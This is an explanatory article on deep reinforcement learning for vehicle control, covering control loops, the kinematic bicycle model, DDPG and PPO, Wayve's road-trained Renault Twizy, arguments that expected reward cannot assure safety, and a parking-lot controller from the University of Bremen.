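# Deep reinforcement learning for vehicle control: how learned policies steer and accelerate, where they fail, and how they are validated

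## What a driving controller computes and how reinforcement learning trains one

A driving controller turns an estimate of where an automated vehicle is, and a target for where it should go, into commands for the motor, brakes and steering. Engineers have usually derived controllers from equations of vehicle motion and tuned them by hand. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network by trial and error. The network makes many attempts at driving a car, usually a simulated one. The designer writes a rule that scores every step, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that its commands earn higher total scores. The trained network, called a policy, can then issue commands many times a second.

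### The control loop

A car's sensors measure only some of the quantities that a controller needs. For example, a satellite receiver may give the car's position but not its heading (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). Software therefore combines successive readings with a model of the car's motion to compute a state estimate, which includes position, heading, speed and steering angle. The controller uses this estimate and the target to compute a command, which the actuators carry out. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command moves the car and so changes the next sensor readings. In an open loop, the car would follow a fixed list of commands and could not correct for a gust of wind or a soft tyre.

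A driving controller has little time to compute each command. *Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Folkers, Rick and Büskens, 2019) describes a full-size Volkswagen that a learned policy drove around a parking lot. The car's software produced a new state estimate every 20 milliseconds and derived a target from it. The network then needed about 1.2 milliseconds to compute an acceleration and a steering rate. The car accepts a steering angle, not a rate, so the software integrated the rate over the next 20 milliseconds to get the angle.

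Control is the last stage in a chain that begins with perception, which turns raw sensor data into an estimate of the car and its surroundings. *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) divides the decision-making that follows into four layers. A route planner picks roads, a behavioural layer picks a manoeuvre such as a lane change, a motion planner draws a path that avoids obstacles, and a feedback controller corrects the car's deviations from that path. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to the lower layers. The *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that researchers working on route planning did not use it.

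The lowest two layers usually run at different speeds, because searching through possible paths takes a lot of computation, while corrections have to come quickly. In *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018) used a planner that updates 10 times a second and, below it, a controller that updates 100 times a second. Learned controllers sometimes merge the two layers. The parking-lot policy received a coarse map of obstacles along with its target, so it had to find a way around them as well as steer. In *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, Sabaa and Emam (2026) kept the layers separate and gave their policy a finished path to follow.

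### The kinematic bicycle model

To train or design a controller, engineers need to predict how the car will respond to a command. For slow driving, a simple model called the kinematic bicycle model is enough. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither slips sideways. A car with wheelbase L (the distance between the axles) and front-wheel angle δ then moves on a circle of radius L / tan δ, so at speed v its heading changes at the rate (v / L) tan δ.

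A simulator advances the model in small steps. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025) calculates each new value by multiplying the rate of change by the time step and adding the result to the old value. The table shows this calculation for one 20-millisecond step, for a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase, a commanded acceleration a of 0.5 m/s² and a commanded steering rate ω of 0.6 rad/s.

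| Quantity | Rate of change | Before | After 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, position of the rear axle along the first axis | v cos θ | 0 m | 0.040 m |
| y, position along the second axis | v sin θ | 0 m | 0 m |
| θ, heading | (v / L) tan δ | 0 rad | 0.00143 rad |
| v, speed | a | 2.00 m/s | 2.01 m/s |
| δ, steering angle | ω | 0.100 rad | 0.112 rad |

The car has moved 4 cm and turned by less than a tenth of a degree. The steering command has changed the wheel angle but has not yet affected the heading. It affects the heading in the next step, when the turning rate rises from 0.072 to 0.081 rad/s, and the car's sideways movement after that. A controller that steers only once the car is off its line will therefore always be late.

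The command is steering rate rather than steering angle because, as Paden and colleagues note, a model that takes the angle directly lets the front wheels jump instantly from one position to another, which no real steering system can do.

The bicycle model fails when the tyres start to slip, and sideways acceleration is the usual measure of how close a car is to that point. Polack and colleagues compared the steering angle that the model prescribes for a given curve with the angle that a much more detailed simulated car needed. They put the limit at 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is gravitational acceleration. Sideways acceleration equals v² tan δ / L. For the car in the table, this is 0.14 m/s², far below the limit of about 4.9 m/s² on a road with μ = 1. At the same steering angle, the car would reach the limit at about 42 km/h, or at 30 km/h on a road with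 half the grip.

More elaborate models ease this limit but don't remove it. *Model Validity in Observers* (Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle, 2025) used recordings from a real Audi A6 to test four models that include tyre forces. At every step, each model started from the car's measured state and predicted the next 20 milliseconds. On drives that exceeded 0.5g of sideways acceleration, the average error in sideways velocity was 31% to 90% higher than on gentler drives, depending on the model.

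### Reinforcement learning in driving terms

Suppose a car has to follow the centre line of a lane and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. The state is everything that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the car's distance from the line, its heading relative to the line, its speed, its steering angle and the shape of the lane ahead. The action is the command, here an acceleration and a steering rate. The transition is the rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and action. In a simulator, the bicycle model can supply this rule. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the current state and action.

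The reward is the number the designer assigns to each step. A simple reward could be the metres of progress along the lane minus a tenth of the distance from the centre line in metres. With steps of 0.1 s, a car that drives at 2 m/s half a metre off the line earns 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 per step. Rewards in practice have more terms. Steinecker and colleagues reward progress only up to a permitted speed, which they lower in curves to limit sideways acceleration. They also penalise deviation from the path, speeding, hard acceleration, fast steering and abrupt changes between consecutive commands.

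Training maximises the expected return rather than the reward of a single step. The return is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the toy car that stays half a metre off the line forever collects 0.15 / (1 − 0.99) = 15, while one that spends two seconds steering back to the centre collects about 19.5. The discount factor and the length of a step together determine how much weight a future reward gets. With the same γ, a reward ten seconds away keeps 37% of its weight at 0.1 seconds per step, but less than 1% at 0.02 seconds per step.

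A policy maps each state to an action or, during training, to a probability distribution over actions. The randomness makes the car try commands to which the network still assigns low probability. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the car follows a given policy from then on, so 15 and 19.5 are the values of one state under two policies. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking that action minus the value of the state. Many training methods make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the parking-lot controller, does this while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

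Designers also decide how often to give rewards. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes sparse rewards, which arrive only at events such as a collision or a completed trip, from dense rewards, which arrive at every step. Sparse rewards are easy to define, but a network that starts out driving at random may almost never reach the goal, which leaves it little to learn from.

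### What the controller cannot observe

A policy driving on a road never receives the full state, although the definition of a Markov decision process assumes that it does. The state estimate contains noise and omits the grip of the road and the load in the car, both of which affect the motion. Other people's intentions are also hidden. A car waiting at a junction may look the same whether or not its driver is about to pull out. Paden and colleagues describe planners that treat such intentions as unobserved variables in a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker receives only evidence about the state. Folkers and colleagues made the simpler assumption that all other vehicles stand still, which is tolerable in a parking lot at walking pace but would not be at a junction.

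Sabaa and Emam tested in simulation how input noise and the choice of inputs affect a policy's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the path. With noise equivalent to about 10 cm of lateral position and 3.6 degrees of heading, the level used in training, the distance rose only from 0.31 m to 0.37 m. At two and a half times that noise, it rose to 1.55 m. The choice of inputs can matter about as much as the training. A policy whose inputs described the path only at the car's current position strayed by 0.46 m, compared with 0.31 m when the inputs also included the curvature and reference speed at points 5, 15 and 30 m ahead.

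### Other ways to compute a command

The oldest of the main alternatives is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It approximates the car's motion by a linear equation, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the deviation from the desired state and u is the command. It minimises the integral of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all future time, where the matrix Q weights deviations and R weights control effort. The best command is u = −Kx, with K = R⁻¹BᵀP, where the matrix P solves the algebraic Riccati equation. For an object that the controller can only push back and forth, with all weights equal to 1, the command is minus the offset, minus 1.73 times the velocity.

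Once an engineer has computed K, each command takes one matrix multiplication. But Folkers and colleagues point out that LQR has no direct way to include an obstacle. It also depends on the linear approximation, which is why it followed paths poorly in the tests reported in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025). Recomputing K at every step keeps the approximation current, but in those tests it took nearly 100 times as long as a neural network, which took 0.1 milliseconds.

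Model predictive control (MPC) drops the linear approximation. At every step, it searches for the sequence of commands that minimises a cost function over the next few seconds, subject to limits on steering, speed and distance from obstacles. The car executes the start of that sequence, then the search begins again from the new state. MPC can handle almost any objective an engineer can write down, but it has to solve an optimisation problem while the car is moving.

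MPC's computing time depends heavily on the software. Sabaa and Emam ran MPC and a learned policy on the same simulated car, with a command due every 100 milliseconds. Their first MPC program missed that deadline, taking 118 milliseconds on average. After they compiled the same optimisation to faster code and started each search from the previous answer, it took 16 milliseconds. The learned policy took 0.4 milliseconds. They concede that this weakens the computational case for learned control, since the compiled MPC easily met the deadline.

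Neither controller was consistently more accurate. On the S-shaped track used in training, the policy strayed by 0.31 m and MPC by 0.47 m, but MPC also reached 0.31 m when Sabaa and Emam changed the weights in its objective function. On 30 random tracks new to the policy, MPC strayed by 0.16 m and the policy by 0.26 m, and both stayed within the permitted corridor. Both failed when the car started at 8 m/s in a simulation with tyre forces, so even an optimiser with explicit limits depends on an accurate model of the car.

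Imitation needs neither a model of the car nor a reward. Engineers record what human drivers observe and do, and train a network to reproduce the human command for each observation. Kuutti and colleagues trace the approach to ALVINN, a 1989 system that steered from camera images with a hidden layer of four artificial neurons. A much larger network from NVIDIA later steered for ten miles on a highway without intervention, not counting lane changes and turns. During training, the network's errors don't affect the next image, which comes from the human's drive. On the road, a small error moves the car to a position the human never occupied, where the network has no example to follow and may err again. ALVINN's developer countered this by shifting and rotating the images so the car appeared off-centre. The network also learns any biases in the recorded drives.

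Reinforcement learning exposes the policy to its own mistakes, since in training it continues from wherever its last command put the car. Folkers and colleagues argue that a function from state to command can combine the speed of LQR with the generality of MPC. The reward can include obstacles, comfort or anything else a simulator can score, and the slow search over possible commands happens during training, so choosing a command while driving takes only one pass through a network. However, the policy has no explicit constraints. MPC rejects any plan that breaks a limit in its own model, whereas a penalty in the reward only makes such behaviour less likely. Training also takes a very large number of attempts, which leads developers to use simulators, and a policy trained in a simulator inherits its errors about the real car.

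## 2015 to 2018: from racing simulators to a car trained on the road

### Continuous commands before 2015

Before 2015, deep reinforcement learning worked best when a controller could choose from a short list of actions. The best-known example was the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari games at human level from screen pixels. DQN learns an action-value function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. To choose an action, it computes Q for every joystick position and takes the one with the highest value. A steering wheel can turn to any angle within its range, so its possible actions can't be listed this way.

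Engineers can divide each control's range into fixed settings, but the number of combinations then grows quickly. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, which has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions with only three settings per joint. A car has fewer outputs but needs finer settings. With 21 levels each for steering, throttle and brake, it would have 21³ = 9,261 possible actions.

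Fixed settings can also make the steering jerky. *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues, 2016) used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, to compare a controller limited to fixed settings with one that gave continuous commands. Both did about equally well on straight stretches, but in bends the fixed-setting controller steered abruptly while the continuous one drove a smooth curve. The two also used different training algorithms, so the settings may not explain the whole difference.

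Researchers had reasons to doubt that a network could learn continuous commands directly. A deterministic policy outputs one command instead of a probability distribution. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) recall in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* that researchers had believed the gradient needed to improve such a policy did not exist, or required a model of the environment. Large neural networks also had a reputation for making value estimates unstable. However, Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007) had reported one early success on a real car in *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*. They used a neural network to learn Q from real driving data alone, and the car learned a steering task in less than 20 minutes.

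### Deep deterministic policy gradient

Silver and colleagues proved that the gradient exists and can be computed without a model of the environment. A year later, Lillicrap and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined this result with the techniques that had made DQN stable, producing an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It trains two networks: the actor, μ(s), which is the policy, and the critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the expected return of a command.

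The critic learns from single steps of driving. Suppose the car was in state s, carried out command a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The critic's estimate for that step should then match

y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)),

which is the reward plus the discounted value of driving on from s′. Training changes the critic's weights to reduce the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)². For example, the toy car half a metre off its line earns 0.15 in a step. If Q′ is 15.2 in the next state and γ is 0.99, then y is about 15.20. A critic that had estimated 15.0 will estimate slightly more next time.

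The actor learns from the critic. Its weights θ move in the direction

∇θJ ≈ average of ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇θμ(s), evaluated at a = μ(s),

where J is the expected return. The first factor describes how the critic's estimate changes with the command, and the second how the command changes with the actor's weights. Suppose the actor outputs a steering rate of 0.10 rad/s and the critic's estimate rises as the rate increases. The update then makes the actor steer a little faster in that state. Nobody has to search all possible steering rates for the best one, either in training or on the road.

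Q′ and μ′ in the critic's target are slow-moving copies of the two networks, and each update moves them only 0.1% of the way towards the originals. Without them, every change to the critic would shift the target it is trained to match. DDPG also stores up to a million past steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive moments of driving are too similar to make good training data. It explores by adding random noise to the actor's commands. The noise drifts instead of jumping at every step, since a heavy object such as a car would barely respond to rapid jitter.

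### Results in TORCS

DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks with the same network design and almost the same settings, but driving was one of its less reliable results. In the racing simulator TORCS, the policy controlled acceleration, braking and steering. The reward at each step was the car's speed along the track, with a penalty of 1 for a collision. Some of the five training runs produced a policy that could complete a lap, but others never learned to drive sensibly. With numerical inputs, the average score was −393 and the best was 1,840. With camera images, the average was −402 and the best was 1,876.

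An older version of the algorithm without the slow-moving copies averaged −911, but its best score was 1,962. The copies seem to have made success more likely without improving the best driving, though five runs are too few to be sure. Results were still inconsistent in later work. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports TORCS tests, over 25 random seeds, of controllers that started from DDPG policies. Their crash ratios ranged from 0.04 on one track to 0.92 on another.

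Other algorithms soon did well in the same simulator. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one that learned from images and, after about 12 hours of training, reached roughly 75% to 90% of a human tester's score with slow and fast cars, with and without opponents. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Safety Based Control for Autonomous Driving* (2016) added a conventional safety controller to DDPG.

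Racing agents have since outperformed people in video games. The agent in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) trained in a version of the game that paused until each command arrived. When the game ran in real time, the agent still beat the best human drivers in 69.3% of laps, compared with only 7.45% for an agent trained in real time. A real car can't be paused mid-drive to wait for a command, so training on one loses this advantage.

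### A car trained on the road

The British company Wayve made the first well-known attempt to train a deep network on a full-size car. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used DDPG to teach a modified Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric car, to follow a lane. The network received an image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, but no map or lane position. It output a steering angle and a target speed, and a conventional controller worked the throttle to reach that speed. According to a company blog post quoted by Tech Monitor, the network had just under 10,000 parameters, compared with about 430,000 in the original DDPG's image-based networks.

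The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the undiscounted sum of rewards is the distance driven before an intervention. However, the discount factor of 0.9 gave much more weight to rewards in the near future. A metre driven 30 steps ahead counted for only 4% of a metre driven immediately.

The network started from random weights and trained on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The car drove with noise added to its commands until it left the lane and could not recover, or until it exceeded 10 km/h. The safety driver then steered it back to the centre of the lane, which took about 10 seconds. Meanwhile, the on-board computer made 250 updates to the network in about 25 seconds. If an episode ended for a reason unrelated to the car's driving, such as another driver wanting to use the road, the team could undo it and restore the earlier network.

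Kendall and colleagues trained one network directly on the image's pixels and another on a compressed version of the image. The compressed version came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Policy | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Training time | Interventions in the test |
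|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 |
| DDPG from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| DDPG from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

So the car could drive the whole road after less than 200 metres of practice. Driving straight ahead needed 11 interventions, so the route did require steering. But the car was tested on the same road it had trained on, at no more than 10 km/h and with no traffic. The 15 minutes also exclude a good deal of preparation. The team had first built a driving simulator and used it to choose the learning rates, the number of updates per episode and the rule for ending an episode.

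Kendall and colleagues describe their 2018 work as the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real car. An experiment in 2007 had already trained a neural network on a real car, but its reward came from GPS measurements of the car's distance from a given path. The 2018 car learned from camera images, and its only sign of a mistake was a person taking over the driving.

### The limits of learning from real mistakes

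Kendall and colleagues note that this reward provides a weaker training signal as the car improves, because interventions become rarer. A beginner that fails every 20 metres makes 50 mistakes per kilometre, while a policy as good as a human driver would make very few, and hardly any serious ones. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the human rate at about one fatal event per 100 million miles. The reward also doesn't depend on where the car is supposed to go, so a policy could score well by avoiding difficult turns.

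Later researchers have got more information from each intervention. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a policy on a real unmanned ground vehicle without any reward. When a person takes over, their method assigns a value of 1 to the human's command and −1 to the command it replaced, so the policy learns both that it made a mistake and what it should have done. But someone still has to watch the vehicle, and these corrections also become rarer as the policy improves.

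Mistakes cost less with small vehicles. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) reports that a policy trained directly on a 1:10-scale race car improved lap times by up to 11.5% over a strong model-based controller. *ReBound* (2026) describes an earlier system that did not need a person to reset the car, because a conventional controller drove it back to a reference path after it left the track. But a single real car collects data only as fast as it drives, whereas a simulator can run many cars at once, and simulation remains the usual starting point. *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about a model car at the University of Minho, gives the risk to the hardware and the need for constant supervision as reasons to train in simulation first.

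By the end of 2019, Wayve itself had turned to training its cars to imitate human driving in cities, as Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the company now trains on tens of petabytes of data and generates synthetic video of events too rare or dangerous to record.

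### Why expected reward cannot assure safety

Two years before the Twizy experiment, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) that rare accidents pose a more basic problem. Training maximises expected return, so a policy with a small chance of crashing can score higher than a safer one if it earns enough reward elsewhere. The designer can raise the penalty for a crash, but a very large penalty makes the expected return extremely hard to estimate.

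Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 for completing an overtaking manoeuvre and −1 for staying behind. A cautious policy completes 90% of its attempts and never crashes, so its average reward is 0.8. A reckless policy completes 99% but crashes once in 100,000 attempts, so its average is about 0.98 − r/100,000, where r is the penalty for a crash. With a penalty of 1,000, the reckless policy averages 0.97, and the cautious policy scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 18,000.

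To keep the probability of an accident below p, the penalty r has to be much larger than 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the example of p = 10⁻⁹, which requires a penalty well above a billion. They also prove that the variance of the return is then at least about pr². With a penalty of 10 billion, this bound is 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹, so the standard deviation is at least about 316,000, even though every attempt without an accident scores between −1 and 1.

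A policy that has exactly this accident probability and averages 0.8 when it doesn't crash has a true expected return of 0.8 − 10 = −9.2. If a developer estimates this return from a million attempts, there is about a 99.9% chance that no accident will occur and the estimate will be about 0.8. If one accident occurs, the estimate will be about −10,000. Getting the typical error down to 0.1 would take around 10 trillion attempts. Policy-gradient methods use these returns to compute each update, so the updates are noisy too. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as an estimate of the average return, but the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

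The argument assumes that accidents are as rare in training as on the road. But a simulator can present dangerous situations more often, and developers can concentrate on the informative data. Liu and Feng show that, under simplifying assumptions, ignoring uninformative data reduces the variance at least in proportion to the rarity of critical events. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. Identifying the critical samples is difficult, because the policy has to learn not only from crashes but also from near misses in which the car did the right thing.

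Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed removing safety from the reward. They split the policy into a learned part, which chooses goals called Desires, and a planner that works without learning. Their example is a double merge, where cars arrive from two sides and some need to cross to the other side. The Desires consist of a target speed, a position across the lanes and a label for each nearby car (give way, go ahead or keep clear). The planner turns these into penalties and searches for the path with the lowest total over the next second. For example, a car that gives way should reach the crossing point at least half a second after the other car. A path on which it arrives only 0.2 seconds later gets a penalty of 0.3.

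The planner also has hard constraints, which no reward can outweigh. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. If the learned part selects going ahead of a car when there is no gap, the planner can't choose a path through that car. The reward only has to cover comfort and strategy, so it no longer needs an enormous penalty.

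Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that this arrangement always ensures functional safety, but that depends on the predictions and the planner. A path can satisfy every constraint and still lead to a crash if another driver does something unexpected. The plan also covers only one second, while a car travelling at 16 m/s, the speed in their example, needs about two seconds to stop even when braking hard. They trained the learned part first on human driving and then in a simulator. Their experiment can't show how well the method works because it used proprietary software and data, and they call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

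## 2019: a parking-lot controller that outputs acceleration and steering rate

Wayve's car learned at low speed on a road with no obstacles nearby. Folkers and colleagues at the University of Bremen doubted that this method would extend to more general driving, so they trained their controller in a simulator. They then used it to drive a Volkswagen Passat plug-in hybrid, with extra laser scanners at the front and rear, around a real parking lot. They presented the work at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in 2019.

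Other software on the car repeatedly chooses a target position, heading and speed (zero if the car should stop there). The controller has to bring the car to that state without leaving the drivable area or hitting anything. This is harder in a parking lot than when following a lane, because the car has to make sharp turns and get through lanes that other vehicles partly block.

### What the network receives

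The first part of the input is a list of seven numbers. Suppose the car is at the point (10, 5) on a map measured in metres and faces along the y axis, so its heading ρ is 90 degrees. The target is at (4, 17) with a heading of 180 degrees. The network would receive these values:

| Input | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Distance to the target along the car's axis | 12 m ahead |
| Distance to the target across the car's axis | 6 m to the left |
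| Current speed | 2.0 m/s |
| Target speed | 2.5 m/s |
| Current steering angle of the front wheels | 0.10 rad |
| Relative heading, real part | cos 90° = 0 |
| Relative heading, imaginary part | sin 90° = 1 |

The first two values come from the difference between the two map positions, (Δx, Δy) = (−6, 12), rotated into the car's frame:

ahead = Δx cos ρ + Δy sin ρ = 12

left = −Δx sin ρ + Δy cos ρ = 6

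With relative coordinates, the network doesn't have to relearn the same turn for every place and compass direction. The list has no target steering angle because it doesn't matter where the front wheels point when the car arrives.

The relative heading takes two numbers because an angle jumps as it passes a full circle. A target heading 1 degree to the left of the car's gives an angle of 0.017 rad, while one 1 degree to the right gives 359 degrees, or 6.27 rad. The two call for nearly the same command but lie at opposite ends of the input range. As complex numbers they are (0.9998, 0.017) and (0.9998, −0.017), which are close together. Measuring angles from −180 to 180 degrees only moves the jump to targets that face the opposite way, which are common when a car has to turn round at the end of a lane.

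Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) argue in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that representations with such jumps are harder for networks to fit, and that the pair (cos θ, sin θ) avoids the jumps for rotations in a plane. They tested networks that output rotations in three dimensions, and in one test representations with jumps gave up to 6 to 14 times the average error. Those figures don't apply to the parking-lot network, which takes the heading as an input, but the reason for avoiding the jump is the same.

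The second part of the input is a coarse grid of the car's surroundings from its own perspective. Each cell contains −1, 0 or 1. The grid combines the obstacles that the laser scanners detect, prior knowledge of the drivable area and the position of the target. Folkers and colleagues don't specify the grid's size or what each value means, though −1 for blocked cells, 0 for free cells and 1 for the target would be consistent. Because the grid is a single snapshot, the network can't detect whether an obstacle is moving, which fits the assumption that all other vehicles stand still.

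### The two commands and their limits

The network outputs an acceleration between −1.2 and 1.2 m/s² and a steering rate between −1.2 and 1.2 rad/s. The simulator also limits the steering angle to 0.55 rad (about 32 degrees) on each side. It keeps the speed between 0 and 3.3 m/s (12 km/h), so the car can't reverse out of a dead end.

These limits determine how far ahead the policy has to plan. At the maximum steering rate, the front wheels take 0.46 seconds to turn from straight ahead to their limit. A car at top speed takes 2.75 seconds and about 4.5 metres to stop. With the 2.8 m wheelbase of the earlier example, the tightest turn has a radius of about 4.6 metres, measured at the rear axle.

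On the real car, the software integrates the steering rate to get a front-wheel angle, then converts that to a steering wheel angle. Folkers and colleagues chose a rate to prevent sudden jumps in the angle, which is also why the bicycle model uses one.

### From the inputs to a command

The network first processes the seven numbers and the grid separately, then combines them. Each unit in a dense layer computes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs and adds a constant. A ReLU unit then replaces a negative result with zero. The table shows how one input passes through the policy network. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

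| Step | Input | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer, ReLU | 7 numbers | 200 numbers | 1,600 |
| Dense layer, ReLU | 200 numbers | 200 numbers | 40,200 |
| Convolution and max pooling | grid | 30 maps, half as wide and high | depends on filter size |
| Convolution and max pooling | 30 maps | 1 map, a quarter as wide and high as the grid | depends on filter size |
| Dense layer, ReLU | the map as a list | 200 numbers | depends on grid size |
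| Dense layer, ReLU | both lists of 200 | 200 numbers | 80,200 |
| Output layer, tanh | 200 numbers | 2 means | 402 |
| Standard deviations | none | 2 standard deviations | 2 |

A convolution slides a small window of weights over the grid and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the same weights can detect an obstacle's edge wherever it lies. Max pooling divides the result into two-by-two blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. The second convolution merges the 30 maps into one, which keeps the next layer small. With a 40-by-40 grid, for example, the single map would contain 100 numbers and the dense layer would need about 20,000 parameters, compared with about 600,000 if it received all 30 maps.

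The policy has about 122,000 parameters, excluding three layers that depend on unpublished sizes. That is more than ten times as many as Wayve's network. Folkers (2019) also wrote a master's thesis on the controller, published as *Steuerung eines autonomen Fahrzeugs durch Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It contains a table of all the layers and an appendix of training settings, so someone rebuilding the network could start there.

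The last layer produces a mean for each command. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and multiplying by 1.2 gives the permitted range. If the weighted sums in the last layer are 0.44 for acceleration and 0.55 for steering rate, the means are 1.2 × tanh 0.44 = 0.50 m/s² and 1.2 × tanh 0.55 = 0.60 rad/s.

During training, the policy draws each command from a Gaussian (normal) distribution around the corresponding mean, so with a standard deviation of 0.2 rad/s the simulated car might steer at 0.75 rad/s instead of 0.60. If a draw falls outside the permitted range, the software clips it to the limit. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of output in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO.

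Each command has one standard deviation, which is adjusted in training but doesn't depend on the input. Folkers and colleagues describe it as a general measure of how certain the policy is about its actions. It can't indicate uncertainty in a particular situation, because it is the same on an empty straight lane as in front of an obstacle the policy has never encountered. A deployed controller would normally use the mean instead of drawing a random sample.

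A second network, needed only during training, estimates the value of each state. It has the same layers as the first but its own parameters, and it outputs a single number without applying tanh.

### Two policies and a reward in two phases

A reward for success alone would be too sparse, because a network with random weights will almost never bring the car to an exact position with the right heading and speed. Stopping at the target is even harder, because from top speed the car has to start braking at the right moment and brake at the maximum rate for about 28 consecutive steps.

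Folkers and colleagues trained two policies because a single policy would have to learn opposite behaviours near the target from a reward that changes with the target speed. DRIVER learns to reach a target while moving and earns reward for quickly reaching the desired speed. STOPPER learns to approach slowly and stop.

Each policy trains in two phases. In the first, DRIVER's reward at each step is

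r₁ = 0.1 · P + [50 if the car reaches the position] + [25 if it also has the right heading],

where P is a measure of squared proximity to the target. The first term gives the network some feedback at every step, even if the car never arrives. Once the policy can reach targets, the second phase adds two terms:

r₂ = r₁ + 0.5 · V + 0.5 · B.

V measures how close the speed is to the target speed, and B rewards small steering angles. STOPPER's reward is similar but gives weight to the desired speed from the first phase on. The paper doesn't specify STOPPER's weights, how close the car has to come to count as having arrived, or how to scale P, V and B.

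The scaling matters to anyone who rebuilds the controller because it can make avoiding the target more rewarding than reaching it. If all three measures range from 0 to 1, a car that waits beside the target for a full 250-step episode in the first phase collects at most 9.2 in discounted reward, far less than the 75 for arriving. With the same scaling, a car in the second phase that drives at the right speed with its wheels straight can collect 1 per step, or about 92 over a full episode after discounting, which is more than it would get for arriving immediately. A car inside a closed area can't drive straight for that long, and few of DRIVER's test episodes ran out of time, so the published policy evidently didn't exploit this, but a policy trained with a larger area or a different scaling might.

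Neither formula includes a penalty for a collision. The network learns to avoid obstacles because a collision ends the episode and the car loses the reward it would still have earned, mainly the bonus of 75 for reaching its target. Five seconds before arrival, that bonus has a discounted value of about 45. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument implies that a loss of this size is far too small to make accidents as rare as public roads require.

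### Generalized advantage estimation

The training algorithm has to estimate each command's advantage from the recorded driving. Folkers and colleagues did this with generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

The method starts with a one-step error. Let V(s) be the value network's estimate for a state (not the speed term in the reward), r the reward for the step and γ the discount factor. The error is

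δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

If δ is positive, the step went better than the value network predicted. The parking-lot paper uses δ without defining it, so this formula has to come from the 2015 work. The estimated advantage is a weighted sum of the errors from this step to the end of the episode:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the reward is 0.05 per step and the value network's estimates for four successive states are 20.0, 20.6, 20.5 and 21.0. With γ = 0.99, the first error is 0.05 + 0.99 × 20.6 − 20.0 = 0.44. The next two are −0.26 and 0.34. The controller used λ = 0.95, so each error has 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94 times the weight of the one before. If all further errors are zero, the first command's estimated advantage is the weighted sum of these three, 0.44 − 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.50.

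The parameter λ sets how much the estimate relies on the value network. With λ = 0, the estimate is δₜ alone. It has little random noise, but any error in the network biases it. With λ = 1, the network's later predictions cancel out, leaving the discounted reward the car collected minus V(sₜ). This estimate includes noise from every random command that followed. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because more data reduces only the noise.

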